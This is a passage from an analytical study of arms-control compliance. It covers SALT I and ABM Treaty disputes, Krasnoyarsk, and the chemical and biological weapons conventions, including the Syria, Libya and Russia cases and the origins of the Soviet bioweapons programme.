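Nixon is harder to classify. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) quotes him telling Kissinger in early May 1972 that "I couldn't care less about" SALT. He thought that the Soviets responded to power and that treaties mattered less than the will of the men involved. But he knew Americans wouldn't pay for a faster arms race during the Vietnam War, and he hoped to exchange progress in the talks for Soviet help in ending it. That would make Soviet help an inducement,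 though Nixon was asking for it and Moscow hadn't offered it. He repeatedly considered giving up the summit over Vietnam, then signed without getting what he wanted.

### What the Soviet leaders seem to have wanted

The best-supported Soviet aim is parity. In 1964, when the Soviet Union was far behind, it rejected an American proposal to freeze both sides' strategic forces. It cited the inspections, but Graybeal thought its inferiority was probably another main reason. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, put off President Johnson's requests for talks, and Kieninger concludes that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only once they had caught up. In May 1969 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked an American diplomat whether Nixon would insist on superiority or accept parity.

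Moscow also had good reason to want limits on American missile defence. Kissinger's staff pointed out that the Soviet Union had few long-range bombers, so its ability to retaliate depended more on missiles getting through. Moscow would probably also have found an ABM race expensive. This motive is inferred, but the inference is fairly strong because it rests on facts from before the signing and the Soviets quickly accepted low ABM limits.

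The evidence that the Soviet Union sought status comes mostly from Americans' later recollections. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal in handling compliance questions with the Soviets, told the senators in 1979 that an agreement had to look good as well as be good, which meant it had to look bilateral. Howard Stoertz of the CIA spoke of how Soviet leaders thought others should treat a superpower. Both men had dealt with the subject for years, but neither was describing a Soviet document. Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives limited and mixed, and sees some reason to believe that the leadership still hoped for a margin of superiority. The Soviet Union may therefore have signed for stability, for status and to constrain the United States, but how much each motive mattered is unknown.

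### How the two sides handled complaints

The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent body in which either side could question the other's compliance. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either government could ask for an extra session, as the United States did in early 1975 to present its first complaints. The commission couldn't rule on complaints or punish violations. It spent most of its time on practical matters, such as agreeing what a crew had to remove or demolish before a missile launcher counted as dismantled.

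Its proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal thought this let each side explain an odd-looking activity before outsiders announced a violation. He also wanted to protect American intelligence. Before each complaint, American agencies reviewed the evidence, the president decided whether to go ahead, and officials worded the complaint to hide how they knew. Graybeal thought Soviet uncertainty about American sensors was one of the best deterrents to cheating. The formula in the previous section used the actual chance of detection, but a government deciding whether to cheat can only go by its own estimate of that chance.

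Buchheim noticed that the Soviets kept the number of complaints from each side roughly equal. If their own activities were getting too much attention, they found something American to object to. They tolerated the word "cheating" in the commission's meetings but resented it in public, and they protested when American newspapers discussed the commission's business and when the US government published a paper on compliance in 1978. A party motivated by reputation would behave this way, but Buchheim thought that most governments would too.

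The commission's privacy caused trouble in Washington. Senator Edmund Muskie complained that the public heard specific accusations of Soviet cheating but only a general assurance that the commission had settled everything. He thought people were more likely to believe the accusations.

### What the Soviet Union did

By 1979 the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet conduct. The best single source on them is the published volume of that year's secret hearing, which omits some of the testimony but includes a State Department report.

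One complaint turned out to be a misunderstanding. In 1973 the United States discovered new silos of an unfamiliar design at several Soviet missile fields. New missile silos would have broken the freeze, but the Soviets said these were hardened posts for controlling launches. By early 1977, further intelligence had convinced the Americans that this was true.

It was less clear whether Soviet concealment broke the agreements. They allowed both sides to continue their existing construction practices and banned only deliberate concealment that impeded verification. During 1974 the Soviets began to hide much more of their work on strategic weapons. None of this prevented the United States from checking compliance, but American officials said they were worried about the trend. In early 1975 they concluded that the concealment was no longer spreading. Two years later they saw a large net over a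 missile silo at a test range. Moscow argued that the Interim Agreement didn't apply to the net, and then took it down.

Graybeal counted the dispute over the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, among the most delicate and potentially most damaging. If the Soviets could adapt the SA-5 to shoot down ballistic missiles, they would have the beginnings of the nationwide defence that the treaty banned. In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed what looked like an SA-5 radar tracking ballistic missiles as they came down towards an ABM test range. When the United States complained, the Soviets replied that they had not tested any air-defence radar in this way, and that the treaty allowed such radars to be used for range safety and instrumentation. The United States had itself stated that exemption in April 1972. The tracking stopped soon after the complaint.

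The State Department noted that a real ABM capability would have required much more testing and visible changes to the rest of the SA-5 system, which never appeared. That makes a secret programme less likely, though it doesn't explain why the radar was tracking missiles. The Soviets may have been testing the limits of the treaty and backing off when someone noticed. They may equally have been using the radar to measure their own missile tests and decided the argument wasn't worth having.

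The clearest breach involved old missile launchers. The Interim Agreement let the Soviets have more than 740 launchers on submarines only if they dismantled an older launcher for each additional one. Under procedures that the commission worked out in 1974, they had four months to finish the dismantling after a new submarine left for sea trials. By early 1976 they had 51 launchers to dismantle and were late with 41 of them. They admitted this before the United States could raise it, promised to finish by 1 June, and agreed to send no more such submarines to sea until then.

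The State Department reported that the Soviets kept both promises. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing CIA documents, wrote that the Soviets had lied in June and hadn't finished until October. The censored transcript doesn't settle the matter. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the commission's procedures, and the only violation he knew of, but he didn't think the Soviets had broken the Interim Agreement itself. Raymond McCrory of the CIA said there was no evidence that they had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. Muskie thought that missing the deadline was at least a technical breach of the agreement, because the procedures spelled out what it required. Graybeal's acknowledgment that the procedures were legally binding supports Muskie's view.

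An earlier report on these launchers is better evidence of Soviet honesty. When the Soviets first went over 740 in 1975, American intelligence expected them to declare an excess of six. They declared 23, and the CIA confirmed the number. The Soviets had already begun to dismantle 34 old launchers to compensate. They couldn't have known the American estimate, so they may have assumed that the satellites had seen everything, but they still declared a larger excess than the Americans had estimated.

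### The SS-19 and the other side's reading

The Interim Agreement prohibited both sides from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones. The United States wanted this rule because of the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile, but the agreement never defined "heavy". American negotiators had tried to set the line at about 70 cubic metres, roughly the volume of the SS-11, the main Soviet light missile, and the Soviets had refused. So on the last day of the talks, the American delegation stated unilaterally that the United States would regard any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy, and that it expected the Soviets to take this into account. The Soviets made clear that they didn't agree.

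Less than a year later, in April 1973, the Soviets tested the SS-19, which was larger than the American statement allowed. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets had known how big the missile would be when they rejected the definition, and that nobody on the American side should have expected the agreement to stop it. A separate rule on silo dimensions was meant to keep the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, and it did.

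In early 1975 the United States complained in the commission that the SS-19 was inconsistent with the American statement. The two sides soon moved the question to the SALT II negotiations. The Soviets had refused a definition in 1972, but under the 1979 treaty they agreed that the SS-19 would mark the upper limit for a light missile.

The Soviets kept to the text throughout, and they had told the Americans directly, before anyone signed, that they rejected the American reading. Graybeal called the "spirit of the agreement" an American invention and said that the Soviets cared only about the letter. Senators felt deceived partly because some of the explanations American officials gave them in 1972 had suggested that the American statement would control the problem. A party's refusal to define a term may be some of the best evidence available about what it intends to build.

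A party's silence during negotiations can be just as informative. Shortly before the signing, the United States gave the Soviets a list of both sides' ABM test ranges that omitted the Kamchatka Peninsula. The Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected the list. In 1975 they installed a new ABM radar on Kamchatka, which the treaty permitted only at a test range, and said there had always been a range there. An older radar on the site made this plausible, and the United States accepted the explanation.

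### What the United States did

The Soviets also had complaints, and Graybeal thought one of them was legitimate. From 1973, American crews strengthening Minuteman missile silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, far larger than those they had used before. Four to twelve silos were covered at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The United States said the shelters were for protection from the weather, but the Soviets objected that they hid the silos from Soviet satellites.

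In early 1977 the Americans cut the size of the shelters by almost half, while insisting they had always complied. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still impeded verification. The United States stopped using them only in May 1979, and the SALT II treaty then banned shelters that impeded verification. Much as the Soviets had done with the net, the United States denied that the rule applied and then gave up the practice anyway, although it took far longer.

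The Soviets also asked about 177 launchers for obsolete American Atlas and Titan missiles. The United States had deactivated the launchers before the agreements but hadn't dismantled them to the standard it now demanded of the Soviets. Graybeal thought the Soviets were mostly trying to even the score, since the US government had sold off many of the sites and anyone could walk up to them. Buchheim was more sympathetic, remarking that Americans saw nothing wrong with leaving the 177 launchers alone "because we are the good guys".

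### Where the race went

The Interim Agreement's largest gap was that it did not limit the number of warheads. In August 1968 the United States had begun testing *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles*, or MIRVs, which allow one missile to carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Neither agreement mentioned MIRVs, which can overwhelm a missile defence. They also make striking first more attractive, because a few missiles can destroy many enemy missiles in their silos.

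Smith had warned about this in 1969, when he told a meeting with Nixon that an agreement that left some weapons unrestricted would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". He wanted both countries to stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no ABMs. Satellites and radar could monitor flight tests, but once a country had tested MIRVs successfully, nobody could tell from a distance how many warheads its missiles carried, so there was some urgency to ban MIRVs before then.

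In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs that allowed production and required on-site inspection. The Soviets replied with a proposal to ban production and deployment but allow testing, with no inspections. Each side's proposal left it free to do what it most needed. The Americans already had test results, but the Soviets still needed them.

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress and be rejected by Moscow, and that they added inspections to ensure the rejection. A ban on deployment really would have needed inspectors to count warheads, so the demand wasn't pure pretext. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also demanded inspectors for a ban on testing, which other officials thought satellites could monitor. If Kieninger is right, anyone who reads a demand for strong verification as a sign of the stability motive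 could be badly misled, since a government can demand inspections because it expects the other side to refuse them.

Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that more nuclear power no longer necessarily brought more political strength. In the same briefing, he assured them that the United States would keep its lead in warheads even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs, because the agreement had confined competition to technology. His deputy, Alexander Haig, put the American total at about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet total at 3,700. The Soviets began to deploy MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year. The Soviet refusal to define a heavy missile and the American refusal to give up MIRVs together led to the SS-19, a missile with six warheads that worried the United States for the next decade.

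In his 1969 memo, Kissinger had already wondered whether uneasiness would push both sides to build everything an agreement allowed. He compared this to wartime rationing, when people buy their full allowance whether they need it or not.

The same contest continued in the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) of the 1980s. Both governments were by then talking about stability, but Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* finds that they used the word for competing aims. A public appeal to stability is therefore weak evidence that a government is motivated by it. The Reagan administration called the heavy Soviet missiles destabilising and presented its own new missiles and planned defences as stabilising. The Soviets defined stability as mutual vulnerability, which meant limiting the advanced weapons and defences in which the United States was ahead. The 1991 treaty was much closer to the American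 definition.

### The charges against the Soviet Union

Laird became one of the most prominent critics of Soviet compliance. After leaving the Pentagon, he wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union had repeatedly and flagrantly violated its agreements. He and other critics raised many charges that American officials had never taken to the commission. The State Department answered the most common of these charges in its 1979 report.

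| Charge | Official reply |
|---|---|
| The Soviets blinded American satellites with lasers. | The satellites had seen large fires along broken gas pipelines. |
| They developed a mobile ABM system. | The new system was quicker to build than older ones, but a single site would still take about half a year. |
| They tested anti-aircraft missiles against ballistic missiles. | The United States had seen no such tests. |
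| They gave the mobile SS-20 missile intercontinental range. | There was no evidence of this, and the United States would detect the necessary tests. |
| They encoded the data that missiles transmit during tests. | They did, but not in a way that impeded verification of the Interim Agreement. |
| They developed weapons to destroy satellites. | The agreements banned attacks on monitoring satellites but not the development of such weapons. |

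Some of these replies concern facts and are fairly persuasive. The pipeline fires, for example, are a specific explanation that American officials had given to the press years earlier. Other replies, such as the one about encoded test data, depend on a narrow reading of the text. The encoding hid information the United States wanted, and it mattered enough that the SALT II negotiators wrote a rule about it.

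The officials also had a reason to be lenient. President Carter had signed SALT II in June 1979 and needed the Senate to approve it, and a finding that the Soviets had cheated on SALT I could have led the Senate to reject it. Senator John Glenn said that an administration spending so heavily to win support for a treaty was unlikely to report major violations of it soon afterwards. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unresolved complaint would get worse over time and damage the treaty more. He had left government that January and spoke only for himself, but he had been the American commissioner until 1976, so he was partly judging his own work.

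The official account is most believable where it includes inconvenient facts, such as the late launchers and the SS-19. Overall, it concluded that every questionable practice had either stopped or turned out to be harmless, and that none had affected the strategic balance. That may well have been true in 1979, but it was out of date within a few years.

### Krasnoyarsk and the American withdrawal

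In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help to direct a nationwide defence. This one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty exempted from this rule. The United States had cited the same exemption in the 1970s, when the Soviets questioned a large American radar in the Aleutian Islands, although that radar was on the edge of the country.

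This time the explanation was false. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the government agreed to dismantle it. Former Soviet officials later said that the military had chosen the site to save money, because a legal location further north would have meant building on permafrost. The military may also have thought that the space-tracking explanation would be believed. If the officials' account is right, the breach had little to do with why Brezhnev had signed in 1972.

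The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty. It too was stretching the text. From the mid-1980s, the Reagan administration argued that the treaty allowed tests of some exotic defensive technologies. That reading suited its Strategic Defense Initiative, but the negotiating record was ambiguous. The technologies weren't ready to test, so the argument had little practical effect.

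By the late 1990s many advocates of missile defence thought the technology was ready. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and American officials worried more about missiles from smaller hostile states. The Clinton administration tried to amend the ABM Treaty to allow more defences, but Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, using the clause that the Pentagon and Kissinger's staff had insisted on thirty years earlier.

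*The Purposes of Arms Control* presents the withdrawal as roughly what the advantage faction had planned, since the treaty had held back Soviet defences while American technology improved. Laird and Packard had left government long before and could hardly have foreseen the new threats that helped persuade their successors. But the two schools of thought divided as theory predicts. People who valued the treaty because it kept both sides vulnerable saw the withdrawal as a betrayal, while those who had valued it as a restraint on Moscow had less reason to keep it once Moscow was weak.

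### How well the predictions held

The prediction about exits was the most accurate. Officials who wanted an advantage asked for a withdrawal clause, and a later government that shared their view used it once the technology had become more important than before and the rival less so. The stability faction was more committed than the theory predicted, since it saw no need for such a clause. The verification predictions were half right. Smith and Rogers favoured the treaty that was easiest to check, but their opponents gave up verification to keep their own options open, and apparently demanded it when they wanted a proposal to fail.

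Motives were much less useful for predicting whether either country would keep to the numerical limits. Both mostly did, whatever they had wanted in 1972, and both put their effort into weapons that the agreements did not limit. The late launchers are the main exception, and they look more like a result of poor planning than of strategy.

The theory predicts that breaches will be most common where they are hard to see, but the Krasnoyarsk radar was an enormous building that any reconnaissance satellite could find. The model can explain this breach only if p means the chance of detection followed by a serious response, which was evidently low in this case. The Soviets might also have expected the dispute to be about the radar's purpose, which satellite images could not show.

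SALT is a poor test of what parties do in secret, because its negotiators chose to limit things that both sides could monitor. The Biological Weapons Convention, which both governments signed the same spring, is a better test because it had no provision for routine inspection.

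## Chemical and biological weapons bans: who joined and who cheated

The treaties against chemical and biological weapons grew out of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas and bacteria in war but let governments keep making and storing them. Many governments, including France, Britain and the Soviet Union, weakened this ban by joining with *reservations*, formal statements that the protocol bound them only towards other members and would stop binding them towards any enemy that used such weapons first. They kept stocks of the weapons so that they could retaliate in kind.

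This left enforcement to the victim. In the earlier formula, a government that broke the protocol stood to lose S, its enemy's restraint, but only if the enemy had gas of its own. Italy used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, though all four countries belonged to the protocol. Neither victim could retaliate in kind. Britain and Germany both had large stocks in the Second World War and never used gas on each other's armies. Fear of retaliation wasn't the only reason, since many officers thought gas was a clumsy weapon, but the pattern is consistent with the formula's prediction.

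The Soviet Union joined the Geneva Protocol in 1928. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, a secret decree started Soviet work on offensive biological weapons that same year. The work was legal, but Soviet leaders wanted to keep it secret. In a 1938 speech, the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said the Soviet Union still adhered to the agreement but was "fully prepared" to use such weapons on an aggressor's own soil. The Kremlin considered this a gross indiscretion. Zilinskas thinks Voroshilov would have had no trouble if he had said only that the Soviet Union reserved the right to reply, but he had told the world that it had the weapons.

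### How the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993 and in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons themselves. Almost every country now belongs. The exceptions include Egypt and North Korea, which never signed, and Israel, which signed but never ratified. Egypt has long refused to give up the option of chemical weapons while Israel keeps its nuclear weapons, and Syria made the same argument before 2013.

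The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or policing, and in a quantity that suits that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to treat water, but putting it in a bomb is illegal. Police may use tear gas to control riots, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

A new member has 30 days to declare its stocks and production plants. It then destroys them while inspectors from the convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), watch and count. The original members had ten years to finish, with extensions of up to five more. Members also declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit a selection of these each year to check the declarations.

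Routine inspection covers only what members have declared. The convention provides for *challenge inspection* to look for anything they haven't. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. Inspectors may arrive in the country with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused state then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, and it may cover equipment, put away papers and negotiate over which rooms they see.

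The United States is partly responsible for these limits on inspections. In 1984 it proposed short-notice inspections with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union resisted until 1987 and then accepted the principle. By 1991 the United States, with Britain and others, was asking for weaker rules to protect its own secret sites, much as it had done in the talks on intermediate-range missiles.

In the convention's first 25 years, no government asked for a challenge inspection. A government that did would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and it would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, which is quite possible when the other side has four days to remove evidence. Members have preferred to send one another written questions, or to invite the OPCW to collect samples after a suspected attack on their own territory. So the most intrusive right in any arms control treaty has probably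 added little to the chance of detection, though it may have worried a few governments.

### Why four governments joined

Most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention never had chemical weapons, so joining required little of them. Eight members declared stockpiles, and four of those joined in very different circumstances.

| Member | Stock declared | Destruction of declared stock | Hidden or used after joining |
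|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 28,000 tonnes | Finished in July 2023 | Nothing known |
| Russia | About 40,000 tonnes | Finished in September 2017 | Other governments accuse it of keeping and using nerve agents, and of using tear gas in war; it denies this |
| Libya | About 25 tonnes of mustard agent, plus ingredients | Mustard agent finished in 2014, the rest in 2018 | Several hundred filled shells, hidden until 2011 |
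| Syria | About 1,300 tonnes | Shipped abroad in 2014 and destroyed there | Bombs, rockets and production equipment hidden; sarin and chlorine used repeatedly |

The United States had decided to get rid of most of its chemical weapons before there was a treaty. In 1985 Congress ordered the Army to destroy the old stockpile, as part of a bargain that let it build a newer type. President George H. W. Bush at first wanted to keep 2 per cent of the stock until every country able to make such weapons had joined. He dropped this condition in May 1991 and gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. When the Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Clinton administration argued that the United States would be destroying its weapons in any case, and that the treaty would make others do the same. The administration was trying to win votes, but its argument is consistent with the 1985 law.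 A good part of American compliance was therefore a selection effect, since the United States joined a treaty that required destruction it had already largely decided on.

The United States supported the treaty but restricted inspections on its own territory. In 1998 Congress passed a law that let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the convention doesn't allow, and that barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. The United States also finished destroying its chemical weapons eleven years late, mainly because of cost and local opposition to incinerators. This fits the view of Chayes and Chayes that many breaches come from difficulty and delay.

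In the 1920s American chemists helped to persuade the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which the United States joined only in 1975. By the 1990s, however, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which also ran the industry's Responsible Care programme, was lobbying for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members of the convention had to stop trading certain chemicals with countries outside it, and the association estimated that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the Senate refused to ratify. Companies had also spent years advising negotiators on inspections and holding trial inspections at their plants, so the final rules protected their trade secrets fairly well. They also didn't want their products associated with poison gas. All these motives favour the ban, and the commercial one should last as long as the export trade does.

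Russia's reasons are harder to document. The Soviet Union announced in 1987 that it had stopped making chemical weapons, and after 1991 Russia had the world's largest stock and very little money. Its leaders said openly that they couldn't destroy it without foreign help. The officers in charge of the programme disliked the idea of destroying it, and by the spring of 2001 Russia hadn't destroyed any of its chemical agent. Destruction sped up as money arrived. The United States alone spent about a billion dollars on one destruction plant, at Shchuchye near the Urals. An inducement theory would predict roughly this timing, though Russia's own budget was also recovering.

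Libya is a clearer case of inducement because both sides said what it would get in return. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government said it would give up its nuclear and chemical programmes, and it joined the convention weeks later. It wanted an end to the sanctions and isolation that had followed its support for terrorism. Some American officials credited the invasion of Iraq, which began around the same time as the talks. But Libyan envoys had offered to discuss their chemical weapons in 1999, when Libya faced no threat of invasion, so the fear of one probably hastened a bargain that Gaddafi already wanted.

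The United States lifted most of its sanctions during 2004. Libya crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs within weeks of joining, but did not start destroying its mustard agent until 2010. It had destroyed about half when equipment failed and the 2011 uprising began. Libya was also openly dissatisfied with what it had received in return. In 2009 it held up a promised shipment of enriched uranium to Russia, and Gaddafi's son told the American ambassador that relations with Washington were improving too slowly. After Gaddafi fell, the new government told the OPCW about several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent that he had never declared.

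### Syria under Assad and afterwards

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syria in response. Syria agreed to give up its stockpile under Russian and American pressure and to avert the air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). President Bashar al-Assad told Russian television that he was acting because Russia had asked him to, not because of American threats. This is hard to believe, since Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention 24 days after the attack, having refused for twenty years.

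Syria declared 46 facilities at 26 locations (OPCW, 2025). Assad's government did much of what it had promised. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that Syria shipped out in 2014 (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026).

Syrian forces were already using chlorine before the last shipment left. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW later concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped it on a village in April 2014. The government attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017, and chlorine killed civilians in Douma in 2018. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) notes that the United States responded to both attacks with air strikes. *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (SRN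 News) reports that Assad's government denied using chemical weapons, but that the OPCW found evidence that Syria had used them repeatedly and that the Islamic State group had also used them.

The OPCW raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration and had resolved only seven by May 2026. The rest involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had, but Syria did nothing. In April 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights, a penalty no member had received before, according to Newsday (2026).

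Theory predicts that a party under threat will do the minimum while the threat lasts, and Syria fits this fairly well. The American threat concerned its stockpile of nerve agents and mustard, and Assad gave up most of that. He could always get more chlorine, because it has ordinary civilian uses. The attacks killed people in front of cameras, so he wasn't counting on secrecy when he broke the convention. He was fighting a civil war that he might have lost, Russia was blocking action in the Security Council, and he may have been willing to accept two rounds of air strikes. A government in that position might have done the same whatever its reason for joining, so the war may explain more of Syria's conduct than the inducement does.

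Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government of Ahmed al-Sharaa let the inspectors go wherever security allowed. The OPCW has information about more than 100 suspected sites that Syria never declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited over 20 sites and found traces of two chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. That month they also found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that they included rockets of the type used in Ghouta, as Flatoff reports. A British diplomat quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* said the finds proved that Assad had lied when he claimed to have no active programme after 2014. The finds certainly show that he had kept weapons back, but whether the programme was still active depends on when his people made them.

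Syria has since declared another production facility and two storage sites, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its observation since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). In July the Executive Council gave Syria its vote back. On 23 November a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). The next day the OPCW's director-general spoke of "important progress" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). A lot of work remains. Someone removed 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo, and Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine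 that he didn't expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

Syria's new government also has inducements to comply, since it wants trade, aid and recognition. According to Newsday, the United States announced Syria's removal from its list of terrorism sponsors the day before Syria regained its vote. But the new government has disclosed far more than Assad did, probably because the weapons aren't its own, so it gives up little by revealing them and embarrasses only its enemies. Inducements are therefore a poor guide to compliance unless one also knows what the party would be giving up.

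The known cases of concealment depend partly on which governments have fallen. Libya and Syria both joined under pressure and hid things, but they are also the two parties whose governments were later overthrown and whose successors opened the files. Nobody has had the same chance to search Russia, India or the United States, so Libya and Syria are weaker evidence than they seem that parties who join under pressure are more likely to hide things.

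### The accusations against Russia

In September 1992, four months before Russia signed the convention, the chemists Vil Mirzayanov and Lev Fedorov wrote in a Moscow newspaper that the country had secretly developed a new kind of nerve agent. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov for revealing state secrets, which suggested that the claim was true, and dropped the case in 1994. Russia never declared these agents, which became known as Novichok.

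In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, a Novichok agent, but identifying the culprit was not its job. Britain accused officers of Russian military intelligence, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack. In 2020 the OPCW found a similar agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had fallen ill on a flight over Siberia. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings and says it destroyed all its chemical weapons by 2017.

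Members responded in 2019 by adding Novichok agents to the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals, and Russia joined the consensus. In 2021 a group of 45 states sent Russia formal questions about Navalny's poisoning. None of them demanded a challenge inspection. It's not obvious what one would have achieved, because a poisoner needs only a few grams, which could be in any laboratory.

The accusations about Ukraine concern a much milder chemical used much more openly. The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that somebody had used CS, a common tear gas, in Ukraine. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says that a Ukrainian inquiry, helped by the OPCW, has now blamed Russian forces. Ukraine is a party to the war, but the OPCW considers its handling of the evidence up to OPCW standards, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames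 Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, replied that the 79-page report rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. He also says that Russia regularly gives the OPCW evidence of Ukrainian chemical attacks, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред* (2026). *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) quotes a statement from late November in which those countries called on Russia to stop immediately.

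The accusations against Russia are hard to connect with its reasons for joining. Boris Yeltsin's government signed in 1993, and the accusations concern decisions taken under Putin a quarter of a century later. Russia destroyed the 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that inspectors could count. If the accusations are right, it also kept a small capability that they couldn't find, and no single motive explains both.

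### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is older and much shorter than the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed it on 10 April 1972, about six weeks before the SALT I agreements, and it took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons designed to deliver them. The convention requires no declarations or inspections, and it set up no agency. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States could each veto an investigation.

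Britain's 1969 draft of the biological weapons treaty banned research aimed at weapons and included a way of investigating complaints. The Soviet Union opposed a separate ban on biological weapons until 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then settled the final text between them and removed both provisions.

President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. His reasons are well documented because, as Zilinskas points out, most of the papers are open. Officials who reviewed the programme that year found that germ weapons acted slowly, depended on the weather and might spread to the wrong people. The United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. It also had an interest in discouraging a technology that might let a poor country kill cheaply on a huge scale. Nixon needed good publicity too, because thousands of sheep had died near an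 Army nerve gas test site in Utah in 1968, and critics at home and abroad were attacking American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would never use the germs anyway and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

Stability, reputation and the wish to constrain others all appear in the record of Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons. But he gave up little, because his advisers had told him the weapons were hardly worth having. He kept the chemical weapons, which his generals valued more. On White House tapes from the week the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, he called it silly and meaningless.

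The United States destroyed its biological weapons and converted the laboratories before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. The exception was about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which a CIA official kept despite Nixon's order to destroy it. A Senate committee exposed this in 1975.

### The Soviet decision

Soviet leaders, by contrast, decided sometime between 1969 and 1971 to build a new biological weapons programme, larger than any before it, that would use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and harder to treat. The programme ran for about twenty years, partly inside the defence ministry and partly in a network of ostensibly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. One branch, codenamed Ferment, worked on human diseases, and another, codenamed Ekology, worked on diseases of animals and crops.

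Every Soviet document from the time of the decision is still secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat scientists, and Zilinskas warns that even their managers weren't cleared to know how the leadership made such decisions. According to the scientists, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, played the leading part. Stalin and Khrushchev had for decades backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, but that anyone who offered it one weapon would get full support.

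According to Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that new biotechnology was vital for weapons. Pasechnik hadn't read the memorandum but had heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. Several former colleagues thought Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ warfare and wanted the funds and power that came with it.

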